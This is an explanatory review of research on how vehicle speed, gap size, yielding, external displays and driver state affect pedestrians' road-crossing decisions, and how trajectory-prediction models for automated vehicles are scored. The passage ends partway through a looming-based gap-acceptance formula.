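# How vehicle speed, gap size, bystanders and other circumstances affect pedestrian crossing decisions and the models that predict them

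## How crossing decisions and prediction errors are measured

Pedestrians often cross roads where there is no signal, so they decide for themselves whether the traffic leaves enough room. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) traces research on these decisions back to the early 1950s. Researchers have watched and filmed crossings, sent out questionnaires and, more recently, put people in simulators. The research is now also useful for automated vehicles, whose software needs to forecast what each pedestrian will do over the next few seconds so that the vehicle can avoid hitting people without slowing its progress by braking for everyone near the kerb.

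Psychologists mostly measure times in seconds and the share of gaps that pedestrians take, while engineers mostly measure the distance in metres between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. Both sets of measures can be applied to a single encounter.

### One encounter at a crossing without signals

Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, used data from a simulator whose walls serve as projection screens. Sixty participants each completed 72 trials, standing beside a single lane 3.5 m wide. In each trial, two cars approached at the same constant speed of 25, 30 or 35 mph, with the second 2, 3, 4 or 5 s behind the first. The participant could walk across between the cars or let both go by.

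In the trials with a time gap of 4 s, the second car passes the crossing point 4 s after the first. Time to arrival (TTA) is the time a single vehicle still needs to reach the crossing point, so it falls as the vehicle approaches. The second car's TTA is 4 s when the rear of the first car passes the pedestrian, and 3 s a second later. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) calculates TTA by dividing the vehicle's distance to the crosswalk by its current speed. This assumes that the speed stays constant, so a car that brakes will arrive later than the calculated TTA, or not at all.

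Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. A pedestrian standing on the kerb is not on a collision course, so there is no TTC, even if the approaching car's TTA is 4 s. Many papers use the term more loosely. Tian and colleagues, for example, write TTC for what is strictly TTA.

Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in a given gap. Researchers record a yes or no for each person in each trial and usually report the share of yeses for gaps of a given size. Some report the average size of accepted gaps instead. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in a convoy and found an average accepted gap of about 5.35 s, after participants had watched five gaps on average. Such averages depend partly on which gaps the experimenters offered.

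Crossing initiation time runs from when the rear of the first car passes until the pedestrian starts to move. It includes thinking time and a bodily delay. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) set the bodily delay at 0.35 s on average, based on earlier laboratory measurements.

The safety margin is the time left between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving there. For two cars at constant speed it follows from the other quantities:

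safety margin = time gap − crossing initiation time − (lane width ÷ walking speed)

At 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian needs 2.5 s to cross the 3.5 m lane. In a 4 s gap, someone who sets off the instant the first car has passed has 1.5 s to spare, and someone who starts 0.35 s later has 1.15 s. Walking speed also affects this margin. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite a mean of 1.49 m/s at zebra crossings, which would increase the margin from 1.5 s to 1.65 s.

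On a real street, the driver also affects the margin. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) reports a median of 2.84 s between car and pedestrian at the moment the pedestrian was about to leave the car's path. Drivers braked when the margin was going to be shorter than they found comfortable. A wide margin on the street may therefore reflect a cautious pedestrian or a driver who braked, whereas in a simulator with constant-speed cars it comes from the pedestrian's choice and pace.

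### Why speed, distance and time cannot vary separately

Distance equals speed multiplied by time, so any two determine the third. A car at 25 mph covers 11.2 m per second. With a 4 s gap between two cars at that speed, the second is 44.7 m away when the first clears the crossing point. At 35 mph with the same gap, it is 62.6 m away.

| Time gap | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 35 mph | Safety margin with an immediate start at 1.4 m/s |
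|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 22.4 m | 31.3 m | −0.5 s |
| 3 s | 33.5 m | 46.9 m | 0.5 s |
| 4 s | 44.7 m | 62.6 m | 1.5 s |
| 5 s | 55.9 m | 78.2 m | 2.5 s |

An experiment cannot change a car's speed without also changing its distance from the pedestrian or the time it takes to arrive, which is one reason studies disagree about whether faster cars make people less likely to cross. If the speed rises from 25 to 35 mph and the time gap stays at 4 s, the car is 18 m farther away. If the distance stays at 44.7 m instead, the time gap falls to 2.9 s, which leaves the pedestrian a margin of less than half a second.

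The last column does not depend on vehicle speed at all. A 4 s gap at 25 mph and a 3 s gap at 35 mph put the car at nearly the same distance, 45 and 47 m, yet the first leaves three times the margin of the second. A pedestrian who judged by distance alone would treat the two alike. (People may rely on neither distance nor time but on looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the eye.)

### What a predictor receives and returns

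The ego vehicle is the one that carries the sensors and makes the forecast. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, replayed recordings from one such vehicle, a Lexus in Tartu, Estonia, through its full software. Laser scanners return a cloud of points, a detector picks out the pedestrians among them, and a tracker links the detections into a history of positions for each person. The predictor takes the last eight positions, spaced 0.4 s apart (3.2 s of movement), and returns one or more candidate paths of twelve positions each (4.8 s). It has to finish within 0.4 s, before the next positions arrive. The history is often shorter than eight positions because the sensors detect some pedestrians only when the vehicle is already close.

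Trajectory prediction estimates where a person will be at each moment, while crossing prediction estimates only whether, when or in which gap the person will cross. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) is a typical example of crossing prediction. It takes camera images, the rectangle that frames the pedestrian in each image, and the ego vehicle's speed, and gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the person will start to cross 1 to 2 s later.

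Researchers often score crossing predictions with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who crossed a higher crossing probability than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For trajectory predictions, researchers instead measure the distances between predicted and actual positions.

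Predicted paths can be converted into predicted decisions, and vice versa. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, did this for drivers deciding whether to go ahead of another car. A predicted path gives the decision directly, because it shows who reaches the contested patch of road first. To get paths from a predicted decision, their method trains one trajectory predictor on accepted gaps and another on rejected gaps, then draws paths from the two in proportion to the predicted probability of acceptance.

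A predictor needs at least the pedestrian's past positions. It may also receive the situational context, meaning features of the encounter other than the pedestrian's own past movement, such as vehicle speed, gap size or whether the vehicle is yielding (slowing or stopping to let the pedestrian cross). The predictor in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) processes the two kinds of input separately, using three long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory of it. At each step, learned weights determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to add. After the last step, the memory is a fixed-length summary of the whole sequence. One LSTM summarises the pedestrian's positions and speed, another the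 distance to the approaching shuttles, and the third where the pedestrian is looking.

Four facts stay constant through the encounter: the angle of approach, whether the shuttle yields, whether a second shuttle follows, and whether the shuttle has an external display (eHMI) that shows pedestrians what it will do. The model adds these directly to the LSTMs' summaries. Further layers then use the combined information to predict a position for each future moment and estimate how uncertain it is. Because this context is added separately, the researchers can remove it and measure how the error changes.

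### Errors in metres

Suppose a model predicts a pedestrian's next three positions, and the predictions are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 m. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these errors, 0.3 m. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last one, 0.6 m. Errors usually grow as the model predicts further ahead, so FDE is usually larger than ADE.

For the same reason, an ADE means little without the length of the forecast. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) predicts 2.4 s ahead, half the span of the Tartu test, and should produce smaller errors for that reason alone. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) measures path errors in squared pixels of the camera image rather than in metres, so the same mistake on the ground produces a larger error for a pedestrian close to the camera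 than for a distant one.

Neither measure accounts for direction. A forecast that is off by 0.6 m along the pavement scores the same as one that is off by 0.6 m into the lane, but only the second error matters much for an approaching car.

The usual baseline for these figures is the constant-velocity model, which extends the pedestrian's last movement in a straight line. In Tartu it had an ADE of 1.61 m and an FDE of 2.97 m over 4.8 s, both averaged over continuously updated forecasts. Zabolotnii and colleagues compared four neural-network predictors with it, and none did better when limited to a single predicted path.

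### Best-of-20 scoring

A person at the kerb may go or wait. A predictor that must give a single path and minimise its average error tends to choose one between these outcomes, ending in the middle of the road, where almost nobody stops. Most recent predictors therefore return a set of candidate paths, often 20. Under best-of-20 scoring, only the candidate closest to the actual path counts, and papers label the results minADE and minFDE. This practice responds to a limitation of the data. In *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) point out that a recording contains only one of the futures that could have followed, so there is no full range of outcomes to compare the candidates with.

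Still, the best-of-20 score understates a model's error, because it selects the path closest to the one the pedestrian actually took, which a vehicle doesn't know when it has to plan. Suppose a predictor gives a waiting pedestrian a 10% chance of crossing and draws 20 paths independently. The probability that at least one of them crosses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the pedestrian does cross, best-of-20 will usually record a small error, even though about 18 of the 20 paths had the person standing on the pavement. At 1.4 m/s, those paths end 6.7 m from the pedestrian's true position after 4.8 s. The score can therefore hide a model's failure to predict that a pedestrian will cross.

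Scoring only the best of several forecasts greatly lowers the published error. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) rescored the predictor SingularTrajectory on the ETH scene, a standard recording of people walking outdoors. Its ADE and FDE were 0.35 and 0.42 m with best-of-20 scoring, but 1.47 and 2.78 m when averaged over 20 forecasts. In the Tartu test, the same GATraj model had an ADE of 1.87 m with one path, which was worse than a straight-line forecast, and 0.92 m with the best of ten, which was much better.

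Averaging over all the candidates is also flawed, because it penalises a predictor for spreading its paths between going and waiting even when the two are equally likely. Finet and colleagues recommend scoring the whole predicted distribution, such as by the probability it gave to what actually happened. Few results are reported that way. Best-of-20 errors are still useful for comparing two models if both had the same number of tries, but their absolute values are unreliable.

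### Harder situations and useful context

Context can affect prediction accuracy in two ways. First, some situations are harder to predict than others, which researchers can test by comparing one model's errors across situations. Second, a model may make fewer errors when it receives the situation as an input, which researchers can test by running versions with and without that input on the same encounters. Finding that errors differ across situations is not evidence that the input improves accuracy, though people easily mistake it for such evidence.

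Suppose, for example, that everybody crosses a quiet street at 1.4 m/s, while on a busy street half the people cross at 1.6 m/s and half at 1.2 m/s. A model that always predicts 1.4 m/s is exactly right on the quiet street but off by 0.4 m after 2 s on the busy one, so the busy street is harder to predict. Adding the street as an input doesn't reduce this error, because the input doesn't distinguish the faster pedestrians from the slower ones, and the best single forecast for the busy street is still 1.4 m/s. The input could improve the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, but ADE and FDE for a single path don't measure that.

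Tian and colleagues expected very few people to accept gaps of 1 or 2 s, most people to accept gaps above 4 s, and individuals to differ most at 3 and 4 s. Knowing that a gap is 3 s long may therefore help a model predict that the decision will be close, but not whether a particular pedestrian will cross.

An input can also be redundant. If a pedestrian has already slowed down because the car is not yielding, their last few positions already reflect this, and a separate yielding signal adds little. A model may also fail to use an input effectively. In the Tartu test, the only predictor that took a map as input had the largest errors. Zabolotnii and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of transferring what it had learned from the maps in its training data.

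Conversely, an input can improve predictions even when neither of the situations it distinguishes is harder to predict than the other. Suppose everyone crosses when the car yields and waits when it does not, and the two cases are equally common and look alike beforehand. A model without information on whether the car yields does best to predict a path halfway between crossing and waiting, which is equally wrong in both cases. Adding that information would remove the error.

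Prediction errors in metres are larger for people who walk fast than for people who stand still. When errors are sorted by situation, a situation can therefore also look difficult merely because it makes people move more.

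## Simulator experiments on vehicle speed, gap size and yielding

In a simulator, researchers can set the speed and spacing of every car and show every participant the same approaching cars. In most of these experiments the cars do not react to the participant, so researchers can attribute differences in crossing behavior to whatever they changed.

Many of these experiments compare two rules a pedestrian might follow. Under a time rule, a person crosses if the car is at least, say, 4 s away. Under a distance rule, the person crosses if the car is at least, say, 45 m away. A faster car covers those 45 m sooner, so people who follow the distance rule accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars.

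Oxley, Ihsen and colleagues (2005), in *Crossing roads safely*, tested people aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75 in a simulated road-crossing task. They concluded that all three groups chose gaps mainly by the vehicle's distance and less by its time of arrival. Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, found that whether people relied on distance or time depended on their age and on time pressure. Their participants judged whether they could cross but did not walk.

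Under a time constraint, every age group accepted shorter time gaps when the car was faster. They missed many opportunities to cross in front of slow cars and made many unsafe decisions in front of fast ones. Without the constraint, young participants chose about the same time gap at every speed, while older participants still accepted shorter gaps as speed rose. Lobjois and Cavallo concluded that people judge gaps by time or distance depending on what the task requires and whether they can do it. In the follow-up *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior* (2009), which used an interactive crossing task, older adults chose longer gaps than younger adults and set off sooner, apparently to make up for crossing more slowly.

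### Design of the Leeds experiment

Tian and colleagues (2023) analysed the two-car crossings from a University of Leeds experiment that adapted Lobjois and Cavallo's design and had participants walk across the road. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the full design. The participants were 35 men and 25 women aged 19 to 36, all of whom had lived in the UK for at least a year.

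The simulator projected images on three walls and the floor of a 9 by 4 m space, and tracking glasses let it adjust the scene to each person's viewpoint. After the participant pressed a button to start a trial, a white car and then a blue car approached from the right at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The cars were 2 to 5 s apart, and the participant could cross between them.

The blue car yielded in half the trials, and both cars kept their speed in the rest. When it yielded, the blue car always braked over 36 m, starting 38.5 m from the participant and stopping 2.5 m away. It therefore braked harder from higher speeds, at 3.40 m/s² from 35 mph compared with 1.73 m/s² from 25 mph. It also stopped sooner, after about 4.6 s of braking instead of 6.4 s.

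The experiment combined three speeds, four gaps and two kinds of vehicle behaviour into 24 scenarios. Each of the 60 participants completed 144 trials in three blocks, in random order. For 40 participants, half of the yielding cars also had an external display. Markkula and colleagues excluded those trials, leaving 7,200, and then dropped another 77 because of missing recordings.

The blue car always started braking at the same place, so when it started depended on the gap and the speed. In a 5 s gap at 35 mph, it was 78 m away when the white car passed, and it kept its full speed for another 2.5 s. In a 2 s gap, it was already braking when the gap opened. When participants decided whether to set off immediately in the longer gaps, they therefore had no sign yet that the car would yield.

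### Acceptance by gap and speed

*Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,270 trials in which neither car slowed down. The table gives the share of gaps people accepted and the average safety margin of those who crossed.

| Time gap | Accepted at 25 mph | Accepted at 30 mph | Accepted at 35 mph | Safety margin at 25 mph | Safety margin at 35 mph |
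|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% | −0.94 s | −1.09 s |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | −0.34 s | −0.39 s |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% | 0.38 s | 0.29 s |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% | 1.21 s | 1.10 s |

For a given time gap, people crossed more often when the car was faster. The difference in crossing rates between 25 and 35 mph was about 14 percentage points at gaps of 4 and 5 s, and 4 points at 3 s. At 2 s, almost nobody crossed at any speed.

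The faster car, at 35 mph, gives the pedestrian no more time than the one at 25 mph but has almost twice the kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. People were more willing to cross in front of the faster car, even though a misjudgement there would injure them more severely.

Tian and colleagues checked whether participants compensated for faster cars by walking faster, and found no significant effect of vehicle speed on crossing duration. Participants also set off slightly later when the car was faster. In the 2 s gap, those who crossed in front of a car at 35 mph had an average of 1.98 s left when they started, compared with 2.16 s at 25 mph. (The second figure exceeds 2 s because some people stepped out just before the white car fully passed.) Safety margins fell as speed rose, but usually by only about a tenth of a second.

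Speed had a larger effect on how many people took gaps that were too short. Tian and colleagues called a crossing unsafe if the safety margin was below zero. With a 3 s gap, 79.5% of crossings at 25 mph and 90.6% at 35 mph were unsafe. Given the acceptance rates, unsafe crossings rose from about 19% to 25% of all 3 s trials.

The car could still miss a pedestrian with a negative margin, because the margin runs until the pedestrian reaches the far pavement and the car did not fill the lane. It was 1.95 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, which left almost 0.8 m on each side. Someone with a margin of −0.34 s who walked at the average pace for that gap was about 0.4 m from the pavement when the car arrived, so it would have narrowly missed them. In the 2 s gap, the average pedestrian was still in the car's path when it arrived.

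Neither the time gap nor the distance alone explains the acceptance rates. The rates changed with speed even when the time gap stayed the same. They also differed when the distance was similar. The blue car was about equally far away in the 4 s gap at 25 mph and the 3 s gap at 35 mph, but people accepted the 4 s gap in 44.7% of trials and the 3 s gap in 27.7%. Tian and colleagues explain this with looming, which depends on speed and distance.

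The time gap still affected acceptance more than speed did. Averaged over the three speeds, each extra second between 2 and 5 s raised acceptance by 20 to 25 percentage points. An extra 10 mph therefore had about the same effect as an extra half second, at least for the 4 and 5 s gaps.

The Leeds results partly disagree with those of Lobjois and Cavallo, whose young participants ignored speed when they had no time constraint. The Leeds participants were also young and had no explicit deadline. The results may differ because the Leeds participants had to start walking almost as soon as the gap opened to use it, which is itself a time constraint.

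### Accepted gaps and estimated arrival times

People could be trying to follow a time rule but misjudging the time. *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014) tested this by giving the same people two tasks with the same videos. Each video showed a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h and then went blank. In one task, participants pressed a key to say whether they would have crossed at that moment. In the other, they pressed the space bar when they thought the car would have reached them.

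The first experiment used computer-generated videos that went blank when the approaching vehicle was 1 to 5 s away. Petzoldt analysed data from 48 students and calculated the gap that each would accept half the time. This gap averaged 3.57 s at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h.

This speed effect is similar in size to the one in Leeds. Interpolating between the Leeds acceptance rates gives a 50% acceptance point of about 4.2 s at 25 mph and 3.7 s at 35 mph, a difference of 0.5 s for an increase of 16 km/h. Petzoldt found a difference of 0.6 s for an increase of 20 km/h.

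Petzoldt's averages also lie between the predictions of the two rules. On average, people accepted gaps of 29.7 m at 30 km/h and 41.3 m at 50 km/h. If they had used distance alone, they would have accepted 29.7 m at both speeds, which is 2.1 s at 50 km/h. If they had used accurately judged time alone, they would have accepted 3.57 s at both speeds. The average gap they accepted at 50 km/h was 2.98 s, about 40% of the way from the time rule's prediction to the distance rule's.

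In the estimation task, participants judged that a faster car would arrive later than a slower car with the same true time to arrival (TTA). Their estimates were fairly accurate overall, with a slight overestimate at 50 km/h. Earlier laboratory studies cited by Petzoldt found that people usually underestimate TTA, especially for slow objects. The absolute errors differ, but both this task and the earlier studies found that people think they have more time before the faster vehicle arrives.

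Petzoldt then recalculated the accepted gaps using each person's own estimates instead of the true times. The averages were 3.80 s at 30 km/h and 3.70 s at 50 km/h, so the difference between speeds shrank from 0.59 to 0.10 s. Any difference was also harder to detect, because individual estimates are noisy and the spread between people roughly tripled.

The second experiment used real videos, filmed on the taxiway of a small airport, and included 22 people aged 20 to 45 and 22 aged 65 to 80. At 30 km/h, the older group wanted gaps about 1.6 s longer than the younger group did, but at 50 km/h the two groups accepted nearly the same gap. When Petzoldt replaced true times with estimated times, the speed effect remained but was much weaker. Partial eta squared, the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, fell from 0.57 to 0.09.

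These results suggest that people who accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars are often misjudging the time rather than knowingly taking a greater risk. They do not prove that people first estimate the time and then decide, because the same visual impression could shape both the estimate and the decision. Tian and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which speed affected arrival estimates and accepted gaps differently, which would be surprising if people based their decisions directly on their estimates.

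Petzoldt's participants sat in front of a screen, and he notes that people usually choose more cautiously when they have to cross for real. The gap lengths the participants accepted are therefore a poor guide to behaviour on the street. The comparison between speeds is more reliable because the task was the same at both speeds.

### How yielding changes the pattern

When the blue car in Leeds braked, everyone eventually crossed, so the researchers looked at when people set off instead of the acceptance rate. The crossing times had two peaks. Some people left early, when the car was still far away, and most of the others waited until it had nearly or completely stopped. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 40 participants who saw displays and found that, when there was no display, most crossings started when the car was more than 42.5 m or less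 than 5 m away.

More people crossed in the early peak when the gap was longer. These early crossers had accepted the gap as they would have if the car had kept its speed, often before it began braking. The rest had rejected the gap and needed evidence that the car would stop.

Early in an encounter, pedestrians cross more often in front of faster cars, but a few seconds later higher speed can reduce crossing. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, summarise earlier findings that pedestrians who wait interpret a low speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is close, and become more likely to cross.

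The braking in the Leeds trials shows why. At 15 m from the participant, a car that had started at 25 mph had slowed to about 15 mph, while one that had started at 35 mph was still doing about 21 mph. A pedestrian would see much clearer evidence at that distance that the car with the lower starting speed was stopping.

Tian's doctoral thesis reports that pedestrians tended to interpret low driving speeds as a sign that the car was giving way, even early in an encounter. A low speed may therefore mislead people into crossing in front of a car that is not going to stop.

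According to research that Wang and colleagues summarise, people also cross more readily when a car stops farther from the crosswalk, because they take this as a strong sign that the driver means to yield. In the experiment that Wang and colleagues modelled, 20 participants wore a headset and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Yielding cars approached at about 25 or 50 km/h and stopped 4 or 8 m away.

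### External displays

Lee and colleagues tested two displays on yielding cars, each with a separate group of 20 people. One was flashing headlights, which British drivers often use to tell others to go first, even though the Highway Code tells them not to. The other was a new design, a slowly pulsing band of cyan light around the windscreen. Each came on when the car began to brake. Nobody told the participants what the signals meant.

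Participants set off 1.10 s earlier on average when the headlights flashed than when the car braked without a display. With the light band, they set off only 0.21 s earlier, and they needed about one block of trials to learn what it meant. Visibility explains part of the difference, since participants noticed the headlights when the car was 31 m away and the light band at 28 m. But few participants set off once they could see the band, so Lee and colleagues attribute much of the headlights' advantage to familiarity.

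The effect varies widely between situations, which the average does not show. The table shows the mean crossing initiation times in the first block for the group that saw headlights.

| Time gap | 25 mph, no display | 25 mph, headlights | 35 mph, no display | 35 mph, headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.77 s | 1.25 s | 3.82 s | 2.36 s |
| 3 s | 3.64 s | 1.54 s | 4.04 s | 2.72 s |
| 4 s | 3.81 s | 2.06 s | 2.73 s | 2.42 s |
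| 5 s | 1.70 s | 1.40 s | 1.75 s | 0.95 s |

At 25 mph, pedestrians crossed 2.5 s earlier with the headlights in the 2 s gap, but only 0.3 s earlier in the 5 s gap. Over all three blocks, the headlights had a statistically significant effect in six of the twelve combinations of speed and gap, none of them with a 5 s gap. The light band had a significant effect in only one combination, the 2 s gap at 30 mph.

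The timing of the display explains much of this pattern. In the 2 s gap, the display was already on when the gap opened, while people without one had to watch the car brake for several more seconds to be confident that it would stop. In the 5 s gap, the display came on 1.5 to 2.5 s after the gap opened, too late to influence the many people who had already set off because the car was far away. A display also adds little for people still waiting once the car has visibly slowed almost to a stop. The effect of the headlights also weakened over the three blocks, as participants became used to how the car braked and started sooner even without a signal.

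Other experiments found that the effect of displays depends on how the car moves. Lee and colleagues describe a test-track experiment by Dey and colleagues in which a display made people more willing to cross when the car braked gently or early, but not when it braked aggressively or kept its speed. Eisele concluded from five experiments in a doctoral thesis that displays can significantly influence crossing decisions, but that vehicle speed and distance remain crucial.

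Displays can also make people pay less attention to the car's movement. In a simulator experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues also describe, participants first repeatedly saw a display that correctly signalled that the car would yield. When the display later came on but the car did not slow down, about 35% of them walked onto the road. The time a display saves therefore depends on its signal always being accurate.

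### Driver attention, zebra crossings and vehicle type

Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (*Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, 2021) tested whether pedestrians cross differently when an automated vehicle has nobody in the driver's seat or someone looking at a phone. Twenty people aged 18 to 33 wore a virtual-reality headset and walked across a one-lane road between two cars travelling at 30 km/h. The time gap between the cars was 3.5 or 5.5 s. The second car had an attentive driver, a distracted driver or no driver, and it yielded in half of the 108 trials.

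Participants said they felt less safe when the driver was distracted or absent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant less risk, they rated the attentive driver 5.69, the absent driver 3.98 and the distracted driver 3.02. But their behaviour hardly changed with driver state, which had no significant effect on whether people crossed when the car did not yield. Crossing initiation times differed by about a tenth of a second or less, and the paper's abstract and discussion are inconsistent about whether people started sooner or later in front of a distracted driver.

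Gap size had a much larger effect on timing. When the car yielded, people set off about 3 s later in the 3.5 s gap than in the 5.5 s gap, because most people given the shorter gap waited for the car to stop.

Driver state may have had a weak effect partly because participants saw the driver too late. On average, they could tell whether someone was in the car only once it was 34 m away, or 4.1 s from arriving. When the 5.5 s gap opened, the car was 46 m away, so anyone who set off straight away had to decide before they could see the driver clearly. In the 3.5 s gap, the driver was usually visible from the start.

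In *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) had earlier compared an automated shuttle with a conventional vehicle. They showed 55 people 360° videos filmed on a two-way street at Delft University of Technology and asked whether they would cross. The vehicles drove at 10 or 20 km/h, with a gap of 2 or 4 s, on a road with or without a zebra crossing. In some videos, the shuttle had a green or red sign on its front window.

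People more often intended to cross when the gap was longer and when there was a zebra crossing. They less often intended to cross in front of the slower vehicle, which surprised the researchers but agrees with the speed effect found in Leeds and in Petzoldt's experiments. The type of vehicle affected how risky people thought crossing was, but not significantly whether they intended to cross. However, people who recognised the shuttle as automated were less willing to cross overall.

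In both Delft-led experiments, perceived risk changed much more than crossing behavior did. Lee and colleagues found the reverse for flashing headlights. People crossed about a second earlier, but their safety ratings rose only from 3.36 to 3.38 out of 4. Questionnaires about how safe people feel are therefore a poor substitute for measuring their crossing behavior.

A zebra crossing also affects drivers, and an experiment with preprogrammed cars cannot measure that effect. Markkula and colleagues therefore connected the Leeds pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet in the same virtual street. The pedestrian walked to the kerb on hearing a tone, which played when the driver was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 s away. Over 1,280 encounters, who went first depended on both the initial time gap and whether there was a zebra crossing.

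### Comparing the size of the effects

Odds ratios allow several of these factors to be compared on one scale. The odds of crossing are the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing, so an acceptance rate of 75% gives odds of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means a change in the situation doubles the odds. The Leeds odds ratios below come directly from the acceptance rates, while those for driver state and the 3.5 and 5.5 s gaps come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people. Small differences between the two experiments' odds ratios therefore mean little.

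| Change in the situation | Odds of crossing multiplied by | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 5.5 s instead of 3.5 s, at 30 km/h | about 12 | Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, 2021 |
| Gap of 5 s instead of 3 s, at 30 mph | 8.7 | Tian and colleagues, 2022 |
| Speed of 35 mph instead of 25 mph, in a 5 s gap | 2.1 | Tian and colleagues, 2022 |
| Speed of 35 mph instead of 25 mph, in a 4 s gap | 1.8 | Tian and colleagues, 2022 |
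| Distracted instead of attentive driver | 1.5 (not significant) | Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, 2021 |
| No driver instead of attentive driver | 1.2 (not significant) | Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, 2021 |

Lengthening the gap by two seconds had by far the largest effect, and the estimates of its size were fairly similar in the two experiments, even though one used projected walls and the other a headset. The effect of speed was much smaller but consistent in direction. The estimates for driver state are imprecise because there were only 20 participants. The 95% confidence interval for a distracted driver runs from 0.96 to 2.42, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of speed.

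These comparisons also depend on the ranges of gaps and speeds the researchers chose. A change from 3 to 5 s covers most of the range in which some people cross and others wait. A change from 8 to 10 s would probably have much less effect, because nearly everyone would cross either way. Similarly, a speed difference of 10 mph is small compared with the difference in speed between a residential street and a main road.

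Average accepted gaps are harder to compare across experiments. Petzoldt's students would accept gaps of 3 to 3.6 s, well below the average of 5.35 s that Ye and colleagues found for automated truck convoys. The trucks may have made people more cautious, but the participants, the gaps offered and the method of calculating the average also differed. People with more trust in the safety of automated trucks generally saw less risk in crossing in front of them, as did those who reported frequent errors or aggressive behaviour as pedestrians.

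## Theories of perception that explain the effects of speed and gap size

Vehicle speed affects people's crossing decisions, although a pedestrian who knew exactly when a car would arrive could ignore its speed, because walking across the lane takes the same time however fast the car is going. Petzoldt proposed that people misjudge arrival times, thinking a fast car will arrive later than a slow one when both are the same number of seconds away. Tian (2023), in *Psychological Mechanisms in Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviour*, objects that this does not explain why speed would distort the estimate. Tian's explanation starts from the image of the car in the pedestrian's eye.

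### How fast the image grows

Seen from the front, a car of width w at distance d covers a visual angle of 2·arctan(w/2d). Beyond a few metres this is very nearly w/d. If the car approaches at speed v, the angle grows at the rate

looming = w·v / (d² + w²/4) ≈ w·v / d²

The distance equals the speed multiplied by the time to arrival t, so the same quantity can be written as

looming ≈ w / (v·t²)

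A faster car therefore looms more at a given distance but less at a given time to arrival, because it is then farther away and looming falls with the square of distance. The table gives the figures for a car 1.8 m wide that is 4 s away.

| | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 15.6 m/s (35 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 44.8 m | 62.4 m |
| Visual angle | 0.0402 rad | 0.0288 rad |
| Looming | 0.0100 rad/s | 0.0072 rad/s |
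| Visual angle ÷ looming | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

A pedestrian who responds to looming will find the faster car about 28% less urgent, although both cars arrive at the same moment.

The last row shows that the time to arrival can also be calculated from the image, by dividing the visual angle by its growth rate, whatever the car's speed, distance or width. Psychologists call this ratio tau. Using it requires measuring the growth rate accurately, and at these distances the growth is slight. The slower car's image widens from 2.3 to 2.6 degrees in half a second. Tian cites a framework by the psychologist DeLucia, in which people judge distant objects by visual angle and looming because the visual system cannot extract anything better, and use time-related cues like tau when objects are near. A person trying to judge time could therefore still make a judgement that varies with speed.

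If pedestrians judged gaps by looming alone, they would find two cars equally acceptable when speed times the square of the time gap (v·t²) was the same for both. Raising the speed from 25 to 35 mph would then lower the gap that half the people accept from 4.2 s to 3.55 s. In the Leeds data it fell to about 3.7 s. Petzoldt's students had an accepted gap of 3.57 s at 30 km/h, from which the same calculation predicts 2.77 s at 50 km/h, compared with the observed 2.98 s. In both experiments, looming correctly predicts that the accepted gap shrinks as speed rises and comes fairly close to the size of the drop, but overstates it.

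### A gap-acceptance model built on looming

Tian and colleagues turned this into a formula for the probability that someone accepts a gap:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = −2.14 · ln(looming) − 9.95

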